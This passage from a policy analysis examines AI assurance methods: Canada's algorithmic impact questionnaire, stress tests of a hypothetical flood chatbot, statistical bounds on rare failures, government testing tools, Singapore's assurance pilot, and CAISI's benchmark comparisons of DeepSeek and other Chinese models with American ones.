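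CERT-In, the national computer emergency team, has gone further towards a working classification. Mint's *Centre issues transparency, safety guidelines for AI* describes 107 pages of guidance that would place AI systems in four tiers (low, moderate, high and critical) based on eight factors, including the severity of potential impact and data sensitivity. The guidance binds the security auditors on CERT-In's approved list but not the companies that build AI. Its main advantage over the Canadian method is that an outside auditor applies it.

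### Whether self-assessments are reliable

Critics can reasonably object that self-assessment rewards optimism. A department that gives reassuring answers gets a lower impact level, fewer duties and probably an earlier launch. This can happen without anyone lying, because staff who have spent a year on a project will tend to believe that its effects are reversible and its data are clean.

The treatment of missing information makes this worse. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells staff to choose the lowest-scoring option when they don't know an answer. That is cautious for mitigation questions, where a low score means no credit, but for risk questions it scores an unknown risk as a low one. If the benefits team could not answer five data questions whose true answers were worth three points each, its raw score would fall from 98 to 83, or 49.1 per cent, and the software would drop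 to Level II. The second assessment, before production, should correct this if staff have found the answers by then.

Teams may use the Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, the online version of the questionnaire, as many times as they need, and it displays the level and the scores. This is reasonable because designs change and a team should be able to see which features cause concern. But a team whose score is near the boundary between two levels can just as easily find out which answer to soften to get the lower one.

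Honest disagreement between assessors may matter less than shared optimism. Suppose two careful teams assess the benefits software, and each answer has an independent random error with a standard deviation of one point. The standard deviation of the total over 65 questions is then the square root of 65, or about eight points. The software, which scored 98 points, would fall into Level II only about one time in twenty. If a hopeful team lowers its answers by an average of a quarter of a point, the errors all go in the same direction, and the total falls by 16 points to 82, which is 48.5 per cent and in Level II.

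Defenders of the Canadian system can point to three checks, the first of which is publication. Applicants, journalists and researchers can read the answers and challenge any that look wrong, and a named senior official has some reason to avoid embarrassment. However, outsiders can't see the data or the software, and may not see the answers until the software is about to go into use, when the department will be reluctant to redesign it.

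Peer review is better suited to catching technical mistakes, because reviewers can question the team directly. But it starts only at Level II, so a team whose overly optimistic answers lower its rating to Level I avoids the reviewers who might have noticed the problem. The consultation paper *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed both peer review and the timing of publication under "Challenges & Risks".

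The third check is an audit, in which an independent reviewer compares the answers with the evidence. Audits could build on existing arrangements, since Treasury Board officials oversee compliance and departments have to keep supporting documents. Auditing a random sample of Level I systems would probably be the most useful, because these systems get the least scrutiny and departments could not predict which ones the auditors would choose.

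There is little public evidence on how well these questionnaires and assessments work. To calculate a completion rate, researchers would need a full list of the automated systems that fall under the directive, but the published assessments cover only the systems that have been assessed. To measure agreement, they would need several teams to score the same project independently. No such figure appears in the Canadian tool's published guidance or in the material on the two Indian projects.

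It is harder still to learn whether assessments change projects. Departments must publish the version they complete just before production, so a project they abandoned after the first assessment may leave no public trace, even though such projects may be the method's greatest successes. Because the published assessments all cover systems that went ahead, even a large collection of them is poor evidence that the questionnaire never stops a project. Treasury Board could learn a good deal by publishing the first assessment alongside the final one, with the reasons for any change in the level. To measure agreement between assessors, it could give each of ten old project files to five teams and see how often the teams arrive at the same level.

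## Tests of performance under faults and unusual inputs

A questionnaire can record that the flood chatbot depends on a live list of shelters, but testers have to disconnect the list to find out what the chatbot tells people without it. They do this as a controlled experiment. They ask the chatbot a fixed set of questions under normal conditions and grade the answers, then apply one defined disturbance, ask the same questions again and grade the new answers. If nothing else has changed, the difference between the two scores is the effect of the disturbance.

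A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so scores often change for reasons other than the disturbance being tested. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines from Singapore's media and communications regulator, therefore distinguishes robustness, which is dependable behaviour when inputs vary, from consistency, which is getting about the same result when a test is repeated. Testers should run the normal test set at least twice before introducing a disturbance. If the score moves from 94 to 96 per cent between those runs, a one-point fall under stress could easily be chance. They should also run the normal set again after removing the disturbance, in case the developer of the rented model updated it during testing.

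### Seven disturbances

The call for stress-testing tools from IndiaAI mentions all seven kinds of disturbance in this table. The examples are invented.

| Disturbance | What testers do to the flood chatbot | A failure to look for |
|---|---|---|
| Shifted data | Ask about a landslide, or a suburb built after the model's training | Flood advice for the wrong hazard |
| Mixed-language text | Write questions half in Hindi and half in English | A misread place name |
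| Noisy images or audio | Add rain to voice messages; cover part of a photographed road sign | Directions from the wrong road |
| Missing services | Disconnect the shelter list or the model | An invented address |
| Traffic surge | Send 10,000 messages a minute | Late or cut-off answers |
| Weak hardware | Run the app on an old phone with a poor signal | Half a message lost |
| Injected faults | Mark a closed shelter as open | The error repeated to families |

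Testers learn more by varying the strength of a disturbance than by testing at one level. Suppose a chatbot answers 95 per cent of questions correctly when they contain no spelling errors, 94 per cent when 5 per cent of the letters are wrong, 92 per cent at 10 per cent and 61 per cent at 15 per cent. A single test at 10 per cent would make the chatbot look robust, although its accuracy falls sharply when slightly more letters are wrong.

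Testers also need to know the right answer after the disturbance. A misspelt street name doesn't change which shelter is nearest, so they can use the same answer key. But if they disconnect the shelter list, the chatbot should probably say it can't check which shelters are open and give a phone number. Testers who kept the old key would mark this reply wrong and might give credit for a lucky guess.

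The AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), from a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, describes a test of Tookitaki's anti-money-laundering assistant. The testing firm Resaro took 100 ordinary queries and altered them with missing values, injected errors, and numerical and logical mistakes. The measures included whether the assistant's written account contained the correct amounts, dates and names.

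Testers know where planted faults are. *AI Agents*, by the Cyber Security Agency of Singapore, describes a trial by the Singapore government and Google in which an AI agent checked government websites and found inactive pages, filler text and wrong web addresses that people had planted. Testers can divide the number of faults found by the number planted to get a detection rate, although planted faults may be easier to spot than real ones.

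To break a service safely, testers usually need a copy of it. *How should evaluators test AI systems as opposed to models*, from Singapore's AI safety institute, advises them to reproduce the system's memory, tools and outside connections faithfully and to isolate the copy from live services. A poor copy can mislead them. For example, if a service's real shelter list fails by sending old data, a copy of the list that stops responding tests a different and probably easier problem.

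### What testers measure

Four measures cover most of these tests:

- Drop in accuracy = accuracy under normal conditions − accuracy under the disturbance.
- Worst-group performance = the lowest accuracy in any group of users.
- Rate of harmful output = harmful answers ÷ all messages sent.
- Time to recover = time when performance returns to its normal range − time when the fault began.

An average drop in performance, like an average failure rate, can hide a language group for which the system fails. In a hypothetical test, testers ask each of 1,000 questions twice, once in standard spelling and once in the mixed, informal spelling people use on their phones.

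| Language | Questions | Correct, standard spelling | Correct, informal spelling | Drop in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 800 | 768 (96%) | 760 (95%) | 1 |
| Bengali | 150 | 141 (94%) | 138 (92%) | 2 |
| Santali | 50 | 40 (80%) | 22 (44%) | 36 |
| All | 1,000 | 949 (94.9%) | 920 (92.0%) | 2.9 |

For Santali speakers, the chatbot went from answering four in five questions correctly to getting more wrong than right, although its overall score fell by only 2.9 points. The Santali sample is small, but even 58 per cent, the top of the plausible range, would be far too low for evacuation advice. Testers who expect a chatbot to do badly for a small group should include far more questions for that group than its share of users would suggest.

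The rate of harmful output depends on whether testers divide by messages received or by answers given. If a chatbot receives 1,000 messages during a surge, answers 500 and gives ten dangerous answers, the rate is 1 per cent of messages but 2 per cent of answers. Testers should report both rates and the number of unanswered messages.

To measure recovery time, testers need to define normal performance in advance, perhaps as accuracy within two points of the usual score for five minutes in a row. Suppose the shelter list fails at 21:00 and comes back at 21:20, but the chatbot keeps using a saved copy until 21:50. The recovery time is 50 minutes, 30 of them after the repair. At 3,000 questions an hour, 2,500 questions arrive in that time.

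### Rare failures

The hardest result to interpret is a clean one. If the true failure rate is p and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in n trials is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

(The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.) After 300 trials without a failure, the chatbot could therefore still fail about 1 per cent of the time. If 20,000 people asked it for advice during a flood, that failure rate would produce about 200 dangerous answers.

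IMDA suggests testing at least 30 to 50 prompts for a narrow topic and 100 to 200 for a wider one, with more edge cases where the risk is higher. If no prompt produces a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 6 to 10 per cent for the narrow topic and 1.5 to 3 per cent for the wider one. Such tests are useful for finding common problems with little effort, but they are much too small to show that dangerous answers are rare.

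IMDA also says that testers need roughly 10,000 prompts to detect a failure rate of 0.01 per cent with 99.99 per cent confidence, a figure that comes from a guest article in the pilot report. This is far too low. The chance of seeing at least one failure in 10,000 independent trials is

1 − 0.9999^10,000 ≈ 0.63, or 63 per cent.

Testers would need about 92,000 prompts for 99.99 per cent confidence. A team that followed the published figure would miss the problem more than a third of the time.

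All of this assumes independent trials, and test questions are often close relatives. Testers may write 30 questions and have a model reword each one ten ways to get 300. If all ten versions always pass or fail together, the test contains only 30 independent trials, and the upper bound is about 10 per cent. Most cases fall somewhere in between. For groups of m related questions whose results have a correlation of r, a standard approximation from survey statistics is

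effective number of trials = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1)r).

With 300 questions in groups of ten and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number of questions is about 55, and the upper bound rises to about 5.5 per cent. When test data are scarce, a practical option, which IMDA also recommends, is to generate a larger set from a small number of examples. This can improve coverage of different wordings, but it adds much less evidence about rare failures than the same number of independent prompts would.

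The bound also applies only to the kind of question testers sampled. If all 300 questions came from a dry week in March, the bound doesn't apply to the failure rate on a night when half the roads are flooded.

### The government-backed tools

Singapore, the United States and India have each paid for software or methods that other organisations can use for such tests. The outputs range from a completed checklist to a single fairness score.

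| Tool | Output | State in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify testing framework (Singapore) | A completed checklist of practices under 11 principles | In use in Singapore's testing sandbox in May |
| Project Moonshot (Singapore) | Benchmark scores and red-teaming results for models and applications | Available; several regional benchmarks still in development in January |
| Dioptra (United States) | Measured effects of attacks and other changes, with a record of each experiment | Release 1.1.0 in May |
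| Nishpaksh (India) | Gaps between groups, a Bias Index, a Fairness Score and an audit report | Available; mainly for models that use tables of data |

The AI Verify testing framework assesses organisations' processes. For example, it recommends that they regularly test for safety and possible harms. A completed checklist can therefore show that a city tested its chatbot, but not how often the chatbot failed.

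Moonshot, an open-source toolkit, pairs each set of test prompts with a way of scoring the answers. For one benchmark of harmful content, the AI Verify Foundation chose a grading model that missed fewer unacceptable answers than the alternatives it considered. In January 2026, IMDA was still developing the benchmarks for Singapore's facts and laws, for harmful content in Singapore, and for the wider region. Until those are ready, a team that relies on Moonshot's ready-made tests will check a Southeast Asian application largely against Western ideas of harm.

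Dioptra is closest to a controlled experiment. *Securing AI Testbed (Dioptra) Documentation* (Booth, Glasbrenner and colleagues, 2021) describes its modular design, which lets researchers change the dataset, model, attack or defence while keeping the other three fixed. NIST released Dioptra as free software in July 2024 to help developers and users measure how much certain attacks degrade a system's performance.

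According to NIST's page for release 1.1.0, its *Dioptra* software saves snapshots of the resources in each experiment and tracks the experiment's full history, so another team can repeat the work. Developers, buyers and auditors can use it. The page still listed access controls as "coming soon", which may put off an agency that wants several outside teams to share one installation.

Nishpaksh has a narrower purpose. IndiaAI chose it in October 2024 as one of its first eight projects, according to CDO Magazine's *IndiaAI Mission Picks 8 Responsible AI Projects* (2024). IIIT Delhi, the technical institute developing it, has since published the source code, and the tool is also on AIKosh, the government's AI resource platform, so it is further along than most IndiaAI-funded projects.

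Prakash, Prasad and Agarwal (2026), in *Nishpaksh*, explain that the tool follows a 2023 fairness standard from the Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government body. Users first answer a questionnaire about the risk of bias, in areas ranging from the data to human oversight. They then choose fairness measures and thresholds for their sector. Finally, the tool compares the model's results for different groups and estimates 95 per cent confidence intervals by resampling the data. The simplest measure is the statistical parity difference:

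share of the privileged group with a favourable prediction − share of the other group with one.

A value of zero means parity. The Bias Index combines several such measures into one number for each model. It is the square root of the average squared difference between the model's values and those of a baseline model treated as fair. The Fairness Score is 1 minus a similar average of the Bias Index over all sensitive attributes, such as race and sex.

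This works only if the baseline is fair, and it wasn't in the tool's own trial. Prakash and colleagues trained three models on COMPAS, a dataset about American defendants that researchers often use to study bias. They describe the baseline as the closest to parity, but its statistical parity difference was 0.187, against 0.106 for the model trained on race without any fairness constraint. The baseline had a larger gap than that model on all five measures they tabulated.

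With those figures, the formula gives the race model a Bias Index of about 0.20. A model with no gaps would get a worse score, about 0.38. One of the five measures also looks wrong, because its formula should make it at least twice as large as another, but the published values are the same size. An auditor should look at the separate gaps before trusting the combined score. Nishpaksh could still be useful for the benefits software, particularly if testers ran it before and after a disturbance. It isn't yet suitable for the flood chatbot, since support for text and images is planned for later versions.

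### Singapore's pilot and sandbox

IMDA and the AI Verify Foundation launched the Global AI Assurance Pilot in February 2025 to learn how to test finished applications. It matched 17 organisations that deploy generative AI with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the 33 were in Singapore and the rest in eight other places. The applications included a hospital tool for summarising medical reports, an airport chatbot, a fact-checker for scams and a tool for screening job candidates. Twelve were for staff and five for the public.

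Each deployer decided which risks mattered most. Inaccuracy and poor robustness ranked highest, followed by breaches of sector rules and harmful content. Many of the tests took 50 to 100 hours of work over two to four weeks. Most firms used a few hundred test cases, so even a test with no failures could not have ruled out a failure rate of around 1 per cent. Two firms used tens or hundreds of thousands of cases.

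Thirteen of the 17 teams had trouble finding suitable test data, the most common difficulty reported. General benchmarks didn't help much with questions about a company's own documents. Changi General Hospital had historical patient records, but people had to relabel them before automated tests could use them. To test a road safety chatbot, the firm Verify AI used a language model to write questions from the chatbot's source document. This method is quick and covers the document well, but it probably misses drivers' questions that the document doesn't answer.

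At Changi Airport, Guardrails AI worked with the business to invent several types of traveller, then used people and a language model to write many unusual questions they might ask. It looked for needless refusals as well as invented facts and toxic content.

Grading free-text answers was another problem. Experts are the most trusted graders but are too slow and expensive for large tests, so most teams (the pilot report gives both 13 and 14) also used a language model as a judge. These judges can favour long answers, grade the same answer differently between runs and share the weaknesses of the model under test. The foundation advises writing the grading instructions carefully and checking the judge against human experts.

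The size of the effect can be surprising. Say that 20 of 1,000 answers are dangerous, and the judge catches 90 per cent of those but also flags 3 per cent of the harmless ones. It will flag 18 dangerous answers and about 29 harmless ones, for a reported rate of 4.7 per cent instead of 2 per cent. If experts have graded a sample, testers can correct for this:

true rate = (reported rate − false alarm rate) ÷ (detection rate − false alarm rate)
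= (0.047 − 0.03) ÷ (0.90 − 0.03) ≈ 0.02.

The correction fails if the disturbance affects the judge too. A judge checked on clean English may be much worse at grading mixed Hindi and Santali, and testers would then count the judge's mistakes as the chatbot's. Testers should have experts grade samples from both the normal and the disturbed runs, in every language.

Some teams relied less on judges by testing inside the application. For the hospital's summaries, the testing firm Softserve compared the facts the model extracted with the correct ones. It then worked out what those facts implied under the medical guideline and compared that with the recommendation. Ordinary scripts could do both checks. The checks also helped to locate the fault, since a wrong recommendation might come from a misread report or a misapplied guideline.

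IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the test results. That probably made it easier for companies to join, but the pilot produced no overall failure rates, so it is better evidence about how to test than about how well the applications work.

The pilot became a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, on 7 July 2025. *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), an entry in the OECD's catalogue of AI policies, explains that tests last up to three months and lead to a published case study or report. Despite its name, the sandbox doesn't provide a software environment for testing, and taking part doesn't give a company regulatory approval.

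By May 2026 the programme had supported tests of 30 applications from 14 sectors, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The total presumably includes the 17 from the pilot, since the latest group had 13. One of the new tests covered a Thai banking technology company's chatbot in Thai, English, a mixture of the two, and Thai in Roman letters. Others were of a clinical guidance chatbot for junior doctors and a chatbot that gives children emotional support.

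Participants in the pilot had asked for common standards, so that two testers would reach the same result on the same system. In May 2026, Singapore announced an accreditation programme for testing firms. Accreditation can establish that a firm is competent and independent, but the best way to check whether firms agree would be to give several of them the same application and compare their findings.

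### The disturbance nobody thought of

Critics of these tests point out that people choose the disturbances, so the tests cover only problems somebody has thought of. A city may test for a surge, a missing list and garbled spelling, then lose its chatbot because a security certificate expires on the night of the flood. No city will test every combination of disturbances either, because if each of the seven can be absent or present at one of three strengths, there are 4^7, or 16,384, possible conditions.

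Testers can cover many causes of failure that they never imagined by simulating the consequences instead. For example, an expired certificate, a cut cable and an unpaid bill can all make the shelter list unavailable, and testers can simulate all of them by blocking access to the list. They can test how the chatbot responds when each service it depends on is missing, slow or wrong. Wrong data are the hardest to handle, because the chatbot gets no error message.

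A library of scenarios can also grow from incidents. In the pilot report's guest article, Safeer Mohiuddin of Guardrails AI argues that self-driving cars became usable mainly because engineers found and fixed failures in rare situations, while the technology itself changed little. His company sells this kind of testing, and other engineers might give more credit to better technology. But the method is sound. If one city's chatbot sends people to a flooded school, every other city can add that case to its tests.

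The method works best when incidents are frequent, reported and not too harmful. Self-driving cars encounter odd situations every day, while a city may have a serious flood once in ten years. Cities would therefore need to share a library of incidents, which India's proposed incident database could supply if organisations report honestly. The method is much weaker for disasters so severe that even one would be unacceptable.

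Testers can roughly estimate how incomplete a library of incidents is. The Good–Turing method from statistics puts the chance that the next incident will be of a new kind at about the number of kinds seen exactly once, divided by the total number of incidents. If a library holds 200 incidents and 30 of them are the only example of their kind, the estimated chance is 30 ÷ 200, or 15 per cent. The method assumes that future incidents come from the same conditions as past ones, so the estimate can be far too low when there is a new model or a new type of attack.

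Developers can also train their systems on a shared library of test scenarios. A chatbot could learn the right reply to a scenario about a flooded school and still fail when the flooded building is a temple. The library's operator should keep some scenarios private and regularly change the places, languages and timing in the rest.

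## Government benchmarks that compare models

A city choosing which model to rent for its flood chatbot needs a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks on which testers score several models in the same way. The city won't learn much from fault tests, because they compare a system only with itself. Since 2025 the US centre at NIST has used benchmarks to compare Chinese models with American ones.

The centre's tasks are mostly in cybersecurity, programming, science and mathematics because these subjects suit automated benchmarks. According to the draft guidance summarised in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices* (Smith, 2026), such benchmarks work best when tasks are structured, have answers that testers can verify and stay the same over time. They work less well when tasks are subjective, change quickly or involve people. Evacuation advice changes by the hour, so the city can use the centre's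 results to rule out weak models but not to pick the best one for this task.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro on nine benchmarks

On 1 May 2026 the centre, under its old name CAISI, published its evaluation of V4 Pro, a model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek. V4 Pro is open-weight, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. CAISI (2026) tested it on nine benchmarks in five domains and compared it with three American models, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 mini and Anthropic's Opus 4.6.

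| Domain | Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber | CTF-Archive-Diamond | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (partly estimated) |
| Software | SWE-Bench Verified | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| Software | PortBench | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| Science | FrontierScience | 79% | 72% | 74% | 74% |
| Science | GPQA-Diamond | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| Abstract reasoning | ARC-AGI-2 semi-private | 79% | 63% | No result | 46% |
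| Mathematics | OTIS-AIME-2025 | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Mathematics | PUMaC 2024 | 96% | 95% | 93% | 96% |
| Mathematics | SMT 2025 | 99% | 94% | 92% | 96% |
| All | Overall score, in points | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

Two of the nine are held-out benchmarks, whose tasks the testers keep private so that developers can't train on them. One is PortBench, which the centre built. A model has to rewrite a working command-line program in another programming language, and hidden tests check the result. The other is a set of abstract puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation. It is only "semi-private", because a limited number of outsiders may have seen the tasks.

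The programming and cyber tasks need an agent, a program that lets the model run commands, read the results and try again. CAISI used the same simple agent for every model and gave each a fixed budget: 1 million weighted tokens per task for PortBench and the cyber benchmark, and 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified. (A token is a short piece of text.) CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) defines the weighted total as all of the output tokens, plus 23 per cent of the unique input tokens, plus 2 per cent of the total input tokens. An agent that wrote 400,000 tokens and read 1 million different ones, but reread them until its total input reached 10 million, would use

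400,000 + 230,000 + 200,000 = 830,000 weighted tokens.

CAISI committed to the suite in advance, so it could not drop a benchmark because V4 Pro did well on it. This protection is limited, because CAISI had known since its first DeepSeek report in 2025 that the company's models lagged most in software and cyber tasks, and any suite with many of those tasks was likely to produce a large gap.

### How item response theory turns answers into one score

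The centre compares models using item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. Here the students are models and the questions are individual tasks. An average of the nine percentages would be a poor summary because a model that gets 60 per cent on a hard test may be better than one that gets 80 per cent on an easy test, and not every model takes every test.

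The method starts with a grid of results, with a row for each model, a column for each task, and a record of success or failure in each cell. A computer then looks for the abilities and difficulties that best fit the whole grid. A task that only strong models solve gets a high difficulty, and a model that solves difficult tasks gets a high ability. In the centre's version,

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) ÷ 400)).

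If ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50 per cent. Each extra 400 points of ability multiplies the odds of success by 10. The odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so a 50 per cent chance is odds of 1 and a 90 per cent chance is odds of 9. An extra 200 points multiplies the odds by the square root of 10, or about 3.2, which CAISI rounds to 3. It does not make success three times as likely:

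50% → odds of 1 → odds of 3.2 → 3.2 ÷ 4.2 ≈ 76%.

How much a gap in points matters in practice depends on how hard the task is for the weaker model.

| Weaker model's chance | Model 200 points higher | Model 400 points higher | Model 460 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 26% | 53% | 61% |
| 50% | 76% | 91% | 93% |
| 90% | 97% | 99% | 99% |

The last column shows the gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.5. A buyer would hardly notice the difference on tasks that V4 Pro solves nine times in ten, but on tasks it solves one time in ten, GPT-5.5 should succeed about six times as often. If the errors in the two scores are independent, the 51-point gap between V4 Pro and GPT-5.4 mini has a margin of error of about 54 points, so CAISI's results don't show which is better.

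The overall score assumes that one number can describe a model's ability. Taken strictly, this means a model with a higher score should tend to do better on every kind of task. Opus 4.6 is 199 points ahead of V4 Pro, but V4 Pro scored higher on FrontierScience and all three mathematics benchmarks. Some of those differences could be due to chance, but overall V4 Pro matches Opus 4.6 in science and mathematics and falls well behind in cyber, abstract reasoning and PortBench. For a buyer who needs a mathematics tutor, the individual benchmark results in the table are therefore a better guide than the overall score.

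CAISI says it chose the one-number version because it is simple and predicts results well, but research on a related problem suggests caution. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, fitted item response models to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. They needed three factors (strictness in refusing, truthfulness and sensitivity to harm in context) to explain most of the differences between the language models. However, they studied how safely models behave, and skill at hard tasks may vary along fewer dimensions.

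The method also comes from exams that thousands of people take. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks usually have far fewer test-takers and far more questions, and that models' abilities may be skewed or bunched into groups. SWE-Bench Verified alone has 489 problems, but CAISI fitted its scale to 35 models, so it estimated the difficulty of each problem from at most a few dozen results.

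Easy tasks add little to the estimate. In this kind of statistical model, a task's information about ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the chance of success. This is 0.25 at 50 per cent and 0.03 at 97 per cent, so a mathematics problem that V4 Pro nearly always solves provides about one-ninth as much information as a task it solves half the time. CAISI weights its five domains equally, but a domain in which every model scores above 90 per cent can do little to separate them. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applied the same theory to biology benchmarks and found that many tasks no longer provided useful information, although the hardest still separated one model from another.

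CAISI ran V4 Pro on only a subset of the 285 cyber tasks and used the fitted model to estimate its results on the rest. This is a sensible way to save money, but the resulting score of 32 per cent depends on the assumption that V4 Pro's ability follows the one-number pattern, so it can't be used to check that pattern.

NIST statisticians Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) recommend using explicit statistical models to analyse benchmark results, partly because this gives better estimates of uncertainty. Jamison (2026) explains in *NIST Publishes New Guidance to Strengthen AI Benchmark Evaluations* that their guidance distinguishes accuracy on a fixed set of questions from accuracy on the wider population of similar questions. For example, a model that solves 29 of the 30 problems in OTIS-AIME-2025 has an accuracy of 97 per cent on that test, but its accuracy on all problems of that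 type could plausibly be between 83 and 99 per cent.

### From points to months

CAISI's headline finding was that V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models. To get a lag in months, the centre plots each model's score against its release date. It then keeps only the record-setters, the models that scored higher than every earlier one from the same country, and fits a straight line to them for each country. The lag is the horizontal distance between a Chinese model and the American line:

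lag in months = gap in points ÷ points that the American line gains each month.

If GPT-5.5 was on the trend line for American models when V4 Pro came out, the gap was 460 points, and a lag of eight months implies that American models gained about 57 points a month. The estimated lag is quite sensitive to that rate. It would be about nine months at 50 points a month and six and a half at 70. CAISI gives margins of error for the scores but not for the eight-month estimate.

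A simpler way to estimate the lag is to find the American model with the most similar score. For V4 Pro that was GPT-5, released about eight months earlier, so the two methods agree. They won't always agree, because matching depends on when companies release models. If no American company releases a model for four months, a tiny difference in score can change the estimated lag by four months.

The gap in points can also widen while the lag in months stays the same, so a policymaker who follows only the lag would miss the change. If American progress sped up from 57 to 80 points a month and Chinese models stayed eight months behind, the gap would grow from about 460 points to 640, and the American model's advantage in odds would grow from about 14 times to 40 times.

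It is also unclear how large a lag would matter. In her December 2026 essay *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian describes asking people in Washington how far ahead of China the United States would need to be before it could safely slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. She argues that the perception of a Chinese threat draws much more on talent, electricity and other supposed advantages than on benchmark results. The American comparisons have no threshold for passing or failing, unlike bank stress tests, which set a minimum capital ratio, and China's own tests of AI services, which have a pass mark.

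### Two months or eight

V4 Pro matched Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old, in DeepSeek's own results, but only matched an eight-month-old model in CAISI's evaluation. The difference could come from training on the public tests, DeepSeek's choice of benchmarks, or how CAISI ran the model.

Comparing scores on public and private tasks is a natural way to check whether a developer trained on test questions. V4 Pro was 5 percentage points behind Opus 4.6 on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 16 points behind on the private PortBench. GPT-5.4 mini, an American model, has nearly the same pattern, with 73 per cent on the public benchmark and 41 per cent on the private one. Developers in both countries may have trained on the public problems, or PortBench may be harder for weaker models. V4 Pro also did badly on the cyber benchmark, which is public. The results are therefore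 weak evidence that DeepSeek in particular had trained on test questions.

The choice of benchmarks explains more. DeepSeek's report left out PortBench, the semi-private puzzles and the cyber benchmark, the three tests on which V4 Pro was furthest behind. PortBench is not available to outsiders, so DeepSeek probably could not have included it.

Critics raised the opposite complaint about the centre. Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026), a post on a small technology site, reported that critics in a popular discussion thread called the evaluation a "hit piece" and argued that private benchmarks are unfair to open-weight models, whose developers can't prepare for them. But a held-out test is meant to prevent preparation, and American developers can't download PortBench either. American developers may even have an advantage, because the centre runs Chinese models on its own servers but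 reaches American ones through cloud services, so the private tasks leave its servers only when it tests American models. Contracts may well forbid the companies to keep the tasks, though.

A better objection is that outsiders cannot check private tasks. If some of PortBench's hidden tests reject correct programs, as happens in many public benchmarks, DeepSeek has no way to find out and complain. CAISI promised in May to publish a detailed description of PortBench and a fuller account of its methods. A description would help, but independent testers would learn more by inspecting a sample of retired tasks and the models' answers to them.

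Commenters also argued that the simple agent and the token limits understated what V4 Pro could do. CAISI partly concedes this in a footnote, saying that its SWE-Bench Verified scores tend to be lower than other evaluators' scores, probably because of differences in prompts, agents and budgets. In its defence, CAISI says it used DeepSeek's recommended settings and gave every model the same agent and budget. This makes the comparison fair under those conditions, but it doesn't measure each model's best performance. A model that reasons at length may run out of tokens on a task that a terser model finishes.

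CAISI also reproduced DeepSeek's published result on GPQA-Diamond, which is good evidence that it had installed the model correctly. But GPQA-Diamond is a multiple-choice science test that needs no agent, so the result doesn't show whether the agent lowered V4 Pro's scores on programming and cyber tasks. The centre could test this by rerunning PortBench with DeepSeek's preferred agent and double the budget, and doing the same for Opus 4.6. Such effects can be considerable. When the centre later tested a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, it used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, without which the mathematics scores were 5 to 10 per cent lower.

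### The series since 2025

| Published | Chinese model | What the centre compared | Main finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Three DeepSeek models | 19 benchmarks, 13 of them on performance | Best US model ahead on almost every benchmark |
| December 2025 | Kimi K2 Thinking | Eight performance benchmarks, plus censorship | Best Chinese model so far; behind leading US models |
| May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Nine benchmarks on one scale | About eight months behind |
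| July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | Nine benchmarks on one scale, plus safeguards | Level with a US model six months older |
| July 2026 | Kimi K3 | Cyber only | Well behind the best US models; ahead of GLM-5.2 |

The series began as an openly political exercise. President Trump's AI Action Plan directed the centre to publish evaluations of leading Chinese models. In NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said that "American AI dominates" and called reliance on foreign AI dangerous and shortsighted. In the tests themselves, the best American model solved over 20 per cent more software and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model, but the gap was much smaller elsewhere.

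In December 2025 CAISI reported on Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. The report gave readers eight separate percentages to compare, with no overall scale and no lag in months. Kimi K2 Thinking scored 93 per cent on one mathematics benchmark, just above OpenAI's GPT-5, but only 40 per cent on a set of cyber tasks where GPT-5 scored 74 per cent. Scores were close in science and mathematics but not on agent tasks, much as they were for V4 Pro five months later.

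Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI judged it about as capable overall as GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of about six months. On cyber tasks alone it matched Opus 4.6 from February, a lag of about four months. CAISI had changed its benchmarks since evaluating V4 Pro, so the two-month drop in the overall lag is not reliable evidence that China is catching up. For GLM-5.2's overall score, CAISI used 15 benchmarks, leaving out the semi-private ARC puzzles, on which V4 Pro had done badly, and adding a new cyber benchmark called ExploitBench. GLM-5.2 showed no progress on PortBench, the one private programming test, scoring 42 per cent to V4 Pro's 44 per cent, each with a margin of about 5 points.

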